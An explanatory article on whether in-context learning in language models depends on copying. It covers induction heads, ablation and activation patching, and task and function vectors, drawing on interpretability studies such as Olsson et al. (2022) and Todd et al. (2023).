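# Does in-context learning depend on copying, and how does it differ from in-weight learning?

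## What do in-context learning, in-weight learning and copying mean?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples or other information in its prompt, without any change to the model. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text better. The weights stay fixed after training, but a model whose prompt contains a few worked examples will often treat the next case in the same way. This ability drew wide attention when OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in 2020. In-weight learning is the more ordinary process, in which the model answers from associations that training has stored in the weights.

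Some researchers think in-context learning is fundamentally a kind of copying, in which the model finds something earlier in the prompt and repeats it. Others think the model forms an internal representation of the task. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because people have used both "in-context learning" and "copying" to mean several different things.

### Three prompts

- *Zorvan Petlick signed the lease on Monday. On Tuesday the landlord telephoned Zorvan*
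- *Review: A joyless slog. Label: foo. Review: Warm and very funny. Label: bar. Review: I wanted my money back. Label:*
- *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:*

A good continuation of the lease prompt is "Petlick". The name is invented, so the model cannot have memorised it and has to take it from the prompt. The weights supply only the general ability to repeat. A familiar phrase would be a worse test because the model might complete it from memory. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates copying with such a phrase, "The cat sat on the mat", but its formal definition uses repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot complete from memory.

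To label the film reviews, the model needs both the prompt and its weights. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Nothing in ordinary text links "foo" to bad films, so the model has to get that pairing from the prompt. But two examples can't teach it English, so it can recognise "I wanted my money back" as a complaint only because of its weights.

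*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses the capitals prompt as an example. To answer it, the model also draws on both the context and its weights, but in a different way. "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the fact comes from the weights. The examples show that the answer should be Egypt's capital, not its currency or language.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did much to establish the contrast between in-context and in-weight learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They describe in-context learning as rapid generalisation from a few examples of a new concept, and "in-weights" learning as a slow process that needs many examples and changes the weights. Their tests used sequences of handwritten characters and labels, and each test removed one possible source of the answer. To test in-context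 learning, they used characters absent from training and assigned the labels afresh in every sequence, so the model could not have stored the answer in its weights. To test in-weight learning, they kept the labels from training but left the character being tested out of the examples, so the model could not get its label from the prompt. The preprint *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the same logic to pairs of tokens.

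In-context learning uses the weights and the prompt together, while in-weight learning uses the weights alone (*Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer*, 2023). The capitals prompt therefore counts as in-context learning, even though the fact itself is stored in the weights. Completing "The capital of Egypt is" with no examples would be in-weight learning. Some theoretical work separates the two more sharply. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, start from a simplified model with two separate predictors and a gate that chooses between them. Real networks can combine the two. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small network that ended up with a hybrid of in-context and in-weight learning.

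### Extractive and abstractive tasks

A second distinction is whether the answer appears in the prompt, regardless of how the model produces it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) call a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt and the model has to retrieve it, and abstractive if the model has to generate information that the prompt does not contain. For example, picking out the one fruit in a list of animals is extractive, while naming the capital of a country that isn't in the prompt's examples is abstractive.

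Extractive tasks can still require more than simple copying. The simplest rule, inductive copying, is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This works for the lease prompt, where the current token is "Zorvan" and "Petlick" followed it before. It fails on an extractive example from Şahin and colleagues, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the task is to give the first word of each list. The current token is the last colon, and "foil" followed the earlier colon, so the rule predicts "foil", but the right answer is "pen". In the film-review prompt, the current token is again a colon, and there are five earlier ones. Even if we count only the two that come after "Label", "foo" follows one and "bar" follows the other, so the rule doesn't determine which to predict.

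The categories also overlap when a task has only a few possible answers. Todd and colleagues list sentiment analysis as abstractive, yet its labels, "positive" and "negative", will usually appear among the examples, so a model can answer correctly by repeating one. Şahin and colleagues control for this with "target-excluded" prompts, in which no example has the same answer as the query. For a conventionally trained model with a billion weights, average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks was 20.6% with standard prompts and 15.1% with target-excluded ones. Some of the accuracy on abstractive tasks therefore probably came from copying, though the drop may exaggerate how much. More than half of the drop came from three sentence-level tasks, where accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. If a task has only two labels, excluding the correct one means that every example shows the wrong one, which pushes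 the model towards it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the experiments on this question use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to it, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

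$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. A head at position $i$ gives each position $j$, up to and including its own, an attention weight $A_{ij}$; the weights sum to one. It then adds up a transformed version of the vectors at those positions:

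$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable parts. The attention weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and the matrices determine what it passes on.

In the lease prompt, with each word treated as a single token, a head at the second "Zorvan" might put 0.9 of its attention on "Petlick". The head copies if its matrices pass on the word's identity in a way that makes "Petlick" more likely as the output. With the same attention but different matrices, it might pass on only the information that a surname belongs here. Heads that attend to the token after an earlier match and raise that token's probability are called induction heads, and they are the main mechanism proposed in the copying account.

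The model's last layer converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to get a probability. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats.

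### Ablation and activation patching

GPT-J, a fairly small model that Todd and colleagues studied, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in total. Researchers find out which heads matter for a task by interfering with the model while it runs.

Ablation disables a component of a model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes information specific to the current prompt, and then measure how much performance drops. Setting the output to zero instead can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and that unfamiliar state may cause the drop. Ablation also requires a comparison with randomly chosen heads, because removing enough of any network will hurt its performance.

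Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe activation patching as overwriting some of the internal values in one run with values saved from another. For example, the preprint *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". One saves the internal values from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the vector at one layer and position replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two cases. To study in-context learning, Todd and colleagues average an attention head's output over prompts with correct examples and insert it into a run whose examples have shuffled labels. If this restores the right answer, the head's output contains information about the task.

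Patching and ablation can seem to contradict each other because patching tests whether a component is enough to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the model needs it. Suppose two heads each carry enough information to produce "Paris". Patching either one changes the answer, but ablating only one changes nothing because the other still supplies the information. The preprint *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, the size of one effect sets no limit on the size of the other. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing.

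### Two measures with one name

The choice of measurement after the intervention also matters. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that the literature already contained two conceptions of in-context learning.

Few-shot accuracy is the more familiar measure of in-context learning. The prompt contains several input-output pairs and one new input, and the researcher counts how often the model gives the right output. For example, Yin and Steinhardt used ten pairs per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. They define "in-context learning" as few-shot accuracy because that is the most standard definition in the literature.

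The other conception has no tasks in it. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more to go on, and one can measure how much easier. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ is the loss at the 50th token of a text and $L_{500}$ the loss at the 500th. A positive value means that the extra context helped. Olsson and colleagues, who called their version the "in-context learning score", defined it with the opposite sign, which is worth knowing when comparing figures. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, one near the end of a 512-token window and the other late enough for the language and type of document to be clear.

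Suppose a model gives the correct 50th token a probability of 0.10 and the correct 500th token a probability of 0.15. The losses are $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$ and $-\ln 0.15 = 1.90$. The token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to a probability 1.5 times as high. The 500th token of any one text may just be an easy word, so researchers average over many texts; Yin and Steinhardt used 10,000. Olsson and colleagues found a similar difference in real models with more than one layer, where it rose from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 within a short window early in training and then stayed there.

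The difference between the losses at two positions can stay the same even when both losses change a lot. A model with losses of 3.3 and 2.9 has the same difference, 0.4, as one with losses of 2.3 and 1.9, although the second model predicts far better at both positions.

A larger problem is that ordinary text repeats itself. Şahin and colleagues examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text and found that at 31.7% of positions, the current pair of adjacent tokens had occurred earlier in the same window. Inductive copying can predict the second token of such a pair, so a model that only copied could achieve a substantial token-loss difference and still fail every capitals prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that in practice the two measures depend on different attention heads, although for the token-loss difference the contrast shrank in larger models. Evidence that a head matters for "in-context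 learning" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

### What "in-context learning is copying" could claim

In its plainest form, the claim that in-context learning depends on copying means that the model takes the token it outputs from the prompt. We can test this without looking inside the model, by using target-excluded prompts, which don't contain the answer. The claim is not always true, since a model can correctly answer "Cairo" when that word isn't in the examples. Target-excluded prompts can also help estimate how much of a model's accuracy on a given set of tasks comes from repeating tokens in the prompt.

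Another version of the claim is that a trained model needs its copying heads to do few-shot tasks, perhaps even tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. The "Cairo" example does not refute this, because a head might copy something other than the final word, such as information about the kind of word that should follow, and leave the rest to later layers. Olsson and colleagues similarly proposed that heads that match similar text as well as identical text might account for most in-context learning in large models, but they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. An experimenter could test this version by ablating the copying heads of a trained model and checking whether few-shot accuracy falls further than it does when random heads are ablated. Because one head can have more than one function, the experimenter would also have to check that the ablated heads were not contributing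 in some other way.

The remaining version is that, during training, models must learn to copy before they can learn anything richer from a prompt. Ablating heads in a finished model cannot test this, because the model might no longer need heads that it needed to acquire its present abilities. It is also not enough that copying and in-context learning appear at the same moment in training, because, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, both might depend on some third development, such as the network learning to combine the work of different layers. A proper test has to change the training. Şahin and colleagues excluded from the training loss the positions that inductive copying could predict, then checked whether the model still learned abstractive tasks. If it does, copying need not come first, but a model trained on ordinary text, with all its repetition, may still have come to rely on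 copying.

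## How do induction heads copy, and what was claimed for them?

An induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head uses those marks to find where the current token last appeared and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out this circuit in 2021 in very small transformers with attention heads but no multilayer perceptrons. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic that included many of the same people, proposed that similar circuits might account for most in-context learning in large models.

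### The circuit step by step

In the text "the cat sat . the cat", the current token is the second "cat", at position 6. Inductive copying predicts "sat".

To make this prediction, a head at position 6 has to attend to "sat" at position 3. Heads set their attention weights by comparing two kinds of vector. The head computes a query $q_i$ from the residual stream at the position that receives information, and a key $k_j$ from the stream at each position that could supply it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weight is

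$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

so the head attends most to positions whose keys match its query.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "sat", it attends to "cat" and writes a vector into the residual stream. This vector in effect means "preceded by cat". Likewise, the full stop gets "preceded by sat" and the second "cat" gets "preceded by the".

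In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "cat", and its keys from the marks that the previous-token head left. Only position 3, "sat", has the mark "preceded by cat". If position 3 scores 4 and the other five positions score 0, the head puts $e^4/(e^4+5)$, or 92%, of its attention on "sat".

The head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ then pass on the identity of "sat", which raises its logit. Suppose the rest of the model would have given "sat" a probability of 0.01, and the head adds 4 to its logit. The odds rise by a factor of about 55, and the probability rises to 0.36. The circuit doesn't depend on the particular words, so it can also complete the invented name in the lease prompt.

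The circuit takes two layers because heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't use each other's output. In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 would contain information only about "sat" and its position. The score between "cat" and "sat" would be the same if the text had begun "the dog sat", so the head couldn't detect which word came before "sat". A one-layer model can still learn in training that "sat" often follows "cat", but that is in-weight learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions that, in theory, one layer can be enough if the model's vectors are exponentially longer.

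Some models seem to use a variant in which the earlier head copies a position instead. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The earlier head copies the position of the first "cat", which is 2, to the second "cat". The induction head then adds one and attends to position 3. This also takes two layers.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well the simple description fits real heads in two-layer models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, he reported replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions and measuring how much of the loss difference between ablated and intact heads this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, with the first token as a fallback, recovered about 65%. Allowing it to match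 two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

### Identifying induction heads

Tracing a circuit through the weights is hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They scored each head separately for attending to the right token (prefix matching) and for raising that token's logit (copying).

The prefix-matching score measures how much attention goes to the right place. For $N$ random tokens repeated once, in the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, it is

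$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

If the sequence is "the cat sat ." followed by its repeat, $N$ is 4. At the second "cat", $i$ is 6 and $i-N+1$ is 3, which is the position of "sat". A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention on the correct token throughout the second copy.

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, so they didn't promote the token they attended to. These are not induction heads, though they would count as induction heads if judged by prefix matching alone.

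Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, deal with this by multiplying the average attention by a measure of copying. To compute this measure, they take the matrix that maps an attended token to its direct effect on the logits, and divide the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is near 1 if tokens tend to raise their own logits and negative if they tend to lower them. But direct effects can also mislead, because later layers may process a head's output before it affects the prediction.

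### The evidence for the 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy.

In models of all sizes except those with one layer, induction heads appeared in the same short period of training in which the token-loss difference rose, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The one-layer models showed neither change. The models' predictions also changed as copying would change them. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. That error is hard to explain without copying, but the evidence from timing is correlational.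 The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

The "smeared keys" experiment changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head's key became a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. In the cat example, the key at "sat" now contains some of the key of "cat", so an induction head can find "sat" without a previous-token head. Unlike an ordinary one-layer model, a one-layer model with smeared keys showed the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference. A two-layer model with smeared keys showed the rise earlier than usual.

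This is causal evidence, but the intervention changed the architecture, not the induction heads. Smeared keys would help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token. The team showed the results only for one- and two-layer models and rated them as weak evidence about large models.

The most direct causal evidence came from ablation in models with up to six layers. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the token-loss difference. In models without multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), almost all of the difference came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, and removing one head may disrupt the MLP in ways that have little to do with copying.

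The researchers kept the attention weights of later heads fixed during the ablation, so the test would miss much of the contribution of previous-token heads, which work by changing where later heads attend. Ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. The researchers attribute this to the model getting worse at ordinary prediction, so context could help more. A model's score on this measure can therefore improve because its ordinary prediction has worsened.

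They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models because of the cost. Other researchers have since ablated heads in larger models and also measured few-shot accuracy. Their results give less support to the claims made for induction heads.

The team also looked in the large models for heads that did more than literal copying, and found two in the 13-billion-parameter model. Both copied random sequences but also matched text that was merely similar. Given a sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the words in the earlier languages that corresponded to what came next. The other worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines of the same type.

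Induction heads would need this fuzzy matching to explain more abstract in-context learning. But the evidence is observational, and examining a few chosen heads can't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Two further arguments connected the small models to the large ones. First, the known circuit could do fuzzy matching without changing its structure if it compared more abstract representations instead of exact tokens. Second, the training curves of large and small models look alike, so the mechanism is probably the same. But larger models have more heads, and the researchers acknowledged that other mechanisms might account for more of the improvement in those models.

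Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. They described their overall case for the claim as "circumstantial". They also wrote of fuzzy matching that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general".

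### When and why the heads form

Later work has shown that the timing depends a great deal on how one trains the model. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different settings, and checked their results on existing models of up to 7 billion. The number of training updates before induction heads appeared was approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

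where $B$ is the batch size (how many sequences the model processes before each update to its weights) and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula predicts that heads will appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences, it predicts about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore require fewer updates but more text. The predicted token counts correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.986, so a figure such as "2.5 to 5 billion tokens" applies to a particular training set-up, not to transformers in general.

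Lv and colleagues found a much longer delay when they tested whether models could use what they had copied. They gave models with 162 million parameters a prompt of 50 random sequences, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and checked whether the model continued with that sequence's last six tokens. The training loss had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at about 15 billion. They compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new cases long after it has fitted its training data.

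The comparison is loose, because the training task here was predicting natural text and the test was copying random strings. The sharpness may also come partly from the scoring. If a model must get six tokens right and its errors are independent, increasing its per-token accuracy from 50% to 90% raises its success rate from under 2% to 53%.

The delay still matters for the 2022 claim because a model can evidently get most of its measured benefit from context well before it can copy an arbitrary string from a long prompt. In these models, the token-loss difference had settled at 0.5 nats after about 4,000 updates, but reliable copying took about 38,000.

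The studies also disagree about batch size. Lv and colleagues found that copying developed after about the same number of updates when they varied the batch size by a factor of four. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts about 40% fewer updates for the larger batch. The results probably differ because the formula predicts when a head's attention pattern first appears, while the copying test measures when the whole model can use such heads reliably. A direct comparison would need both measurements on the same models.

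Induction heads form only if the training text makes copying useful. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of two aspects of repetition, frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token recurs, and reliability is how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before.

When the frequency was 0.1, induction heads formed if the reliability was at least 0.3. When the reliability was 0.1, they never formed, no matter how often tokens recurred. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the figures reversed, but only the first produced induction heads. Their formation therefore depends most on whether copying usually gives the right answer.

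Induction heads did not always form even when frequency and reliability were both high. If each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even with both values at 0.9, although other measures showed some copying. At borderline values, induction heads formed only if the text, like natural language, had a few very common tokens and groups of tokens that behave alike. Models trained on real English in stretches of 16 tokens or fewer never developed induction heads, probably because such short stretches contain too little repetition.

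### What the heads do in longer text

The simple rule doesn't specify what to do when a token has occurred several times, as in the film-review prompt. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz looked at five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and another about equally to all of them.

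When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. This could be because the heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, so the scrambled copy would no longer match. In a harder test, the prompt mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase. One head at first attended to all the versions alike, and later mainly to earlier copies of the version that contained the current token. The researchers suggest that some form of learning happens within the prompt, but they examined only attention patterns and ablated nothing, so it isn't clear how much these differences in attention affect the model's predictions.

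Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested how a repeated word affects models' predictions. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list, as expected from inductive copying. Llama 3.1 barely showed this pattern, and the version of Mistral without instruction training favoured the repeated word itself.

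The tendency was weak in absolute terms, which makes sense when a single repeated word is the only sign of a pattern. Gemma 2 without instruction training gave the following word a probability of 7.1%. Removing 30 induction heads lowered this to 0.2%, while removing 30 random heads lowered it to 2.2%. In the other models, removing 100 random heads raised the probability, so general damage doesn't explain the effect of removing induction heads.

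The researchers then tested list copying as a few-shot task, with lists of 14 letters. After recalling a letter, the instruction-trained Llama went on to the next one in the list 98% of the time. It did so 28% of the time with 50 induction heads removed, and 90% of the time with 50 random heads removed. Other comparisons were less clear. Removing 25 random heads from the version without instruction training did slightly more harm than removing 25 induction heads, and removing 100 heads of either kind badly damaged every model tested.

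These results support the idea that induction heads play a causal role in models far larger than those in which Olsson and colleagues ablated heads. But the task was to copy a list, so the results don't show whether a model needs the same heads for a prompt like the one about capitals, which doesn't contain the answer.

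## Does few-shot accuracy depend on task vectors or on induction heads?

Induction heads can explain how a model recites a list, but not how it gets from "Egypt" to "Cairo" when "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. In 2023, two research teams independently described a possible mechanism for this. When a model reads a few worked examples, it forms an internal vector, called a task vector, that represents the task. Inserting this vector into a run without examples can make the model do the same task on a new input. A few attention heads contribute most of the task information, and most of these are not the heads with the strongest induction behaviour. Researchers have since disagreed about which heads few-shot accuracy depends on.

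### One hidden state as a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started from the idea that in-context learning has two stages. The model first derives a rule from the examples and then applies it to the query. If $S$ is the set of examples, $x$ the query and $T([S,x])$ the model's output, the hypothesis is that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

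Here $\theta$ is a single vector that depends only on the examples. The function $f$ is the rest of the model's computation, which uses $\theta$ and the query but not the examples themselves.

In an ordinary run, every layer can use both the examples and the query, so the stages can't be separated. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs. For the capitals task, the first prompt could be "Greece → Athens, China → Beijing, Peru →", where Peru is a dummy query. They saved the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Egypt →" alone and, at layer $L$, replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Since the second prompt contains no examples and the first doesn't mention Egypt, the saved vector must have carried the task if the model answers "Cairo".

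The researchers tried different layers on a separate set of inputs and chose the one that worked best, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models. They then tested seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor vector, their accuracy was 10–20%. On country capitals, LLaMA 13B, a model from Meta, scored 17% with neither, 84% with the vector and 86% with examples. GPT-J scored 19%, 72% and 80% in the same three conditions.

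The vector worked much less well than examples on some tasks. GPT-J converted letters to lower case 46% of the time with the vector and 100% of the time with examples. Pythia 2.8B, an openly available research model, translated English words into Spanish with 26% accuracy with the vector and 76% with examples. In a few cases the vector did better. GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 100% of the time with the vector and 86% of the time with examples.

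These tests show that the vector can replace the examples, but a model might use it differently when the examples are still there. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. When the examples showed the last item of a list and the vector came from the first-item task, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" task, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples, but the output mostly followed the vector. However, inserting the vector also erased whatever the model had already gathered about the original task at that position, so the test can't establish that the later layers of an undisturbed model ignore the examples.

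Not every transformer forms clear task vectors. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors remained noisy in transformers trained from scratch on artificial problems, and proposes a training change that encourages clear ones to form.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that bring the task information to the last position. They examined only the attention heads, which move information between positions. Their method first runs the model on a set $P_t$ of correct prompts for a task $t$ and averages the output of each head at the last token:

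$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$.

Next, they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent relation. They replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. If $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, the effect of the head is

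$$f\bigl(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\bigr)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Suppose the shuffled prompt is "Greece: Beijing, China: Lima, Peru: Athens, Egypt:" and the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10. Replacing one head's output with its average output on correctly paired capitals prompts raises the probability to 0.16, so the head's effect on this prompt is 0.06. The head's function-vector score is the average of this effect over many prompts and tasks, so a head that helps only with capitals will score low.

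Finally, they take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

This sum is the function vector, and the heads in $\mathcal{A}$ are function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters). They applied the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

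On six representative tasks, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy without examples rose more, from 8.2% to 83.8%. GPT-J did somewhat worse on 34 further tasks, reaching 46.1% without examples when given the function vector.

These percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. That makes them hard to compare with the 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues reported. Another difference is that Hendel and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream at one position, using the layer that worked best, whereas Todd and colleagues added the output of a few heads at a fixed depth. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual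 stream, GPT-J reached only 9.5% without examples. Selecting heads by their causal effect therefore gave a much better vector, at least when they added it to the stream rather than replacing the stream with it.

### The prompt specifies the task and the weights supply the fact

The function vector for capitals is an average over prompts about many countries, so it can't contain the answer to each new query. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the words "When you think of Netherlands," and it mentioned tulips, windmills and cheese. When they added the function vector, it mentioned Amsterdam. Since the text supplied the country and the vector supplied the relation, the link between the Netherlands and Amsterdam must have come from the weights.

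Part of the vector's effect on capitals comes from making all capital cities more likely, after which "Netherlands" is enough to favour Amsterdam, but the vector must also contain something else. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly into scores for tokens, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test whether raising these scores explained the whole effect, they constructed other vectors that gave almost the same scores. Without examples, the original capitals vector achieved 83.2% accuracy, a substitute that matched its top 100 tokens achieved 58.1%, and one that matched the whole vocabulary achieved 29.0%. For antonyms, the figures in the same order were 48.2%, 4.8% and 39.6%.

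The vector also had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers. Later layers probably use the vector together with the country name to retrieve the capital, and adding it late leaves too few layers to do this. If the vector only raised the scores of capital cities, adding it late should have worked too.

Some function vectors can also be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country" in a list, added the vector for "copy the last country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first country". The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. This suggests that selecting an item from the prompt and transforming it are partly separate operations. But with a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, GPT-J was only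 6% accurate, compared with 45% from examples.

Function-vector heads still resemble induction heads in one way. In GPT-J, the ten heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "Athens" and "Beijing", which is similar to how an induction head attends. However, some of the ten did not behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. They also pass on different information from induction heads. A head that only made "Athens" and "Beijing" more likely would not help the model answer "Cairo". The finding is therefore compatible with a loose version of the copying account, in which heads transfer information about the answers, but not with one in which they transfer only the answers themselves.

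### Tasks that a single vector does not capture

Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that complex tasks might need more than one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offered a mathematical reason, proposing that an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from the original ones.

Their theory uses transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the exponentials. The inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ are vectors, and the task is to apply an unknown matrix $W$, so that $y_i = Wx_i$. In the simplest case, a layer estimates this matrix from $n$ examples as

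$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. An estimate from $n$ examples can have a rank of up to $n$. If a task vector blends the examples with weights $\beta_i$, the model receives only one input, $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and one output, $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. Its estimate is then

$$W' \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

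which has rank one. For any input, the result is a multiple of the same vector, $\bar{y}$.

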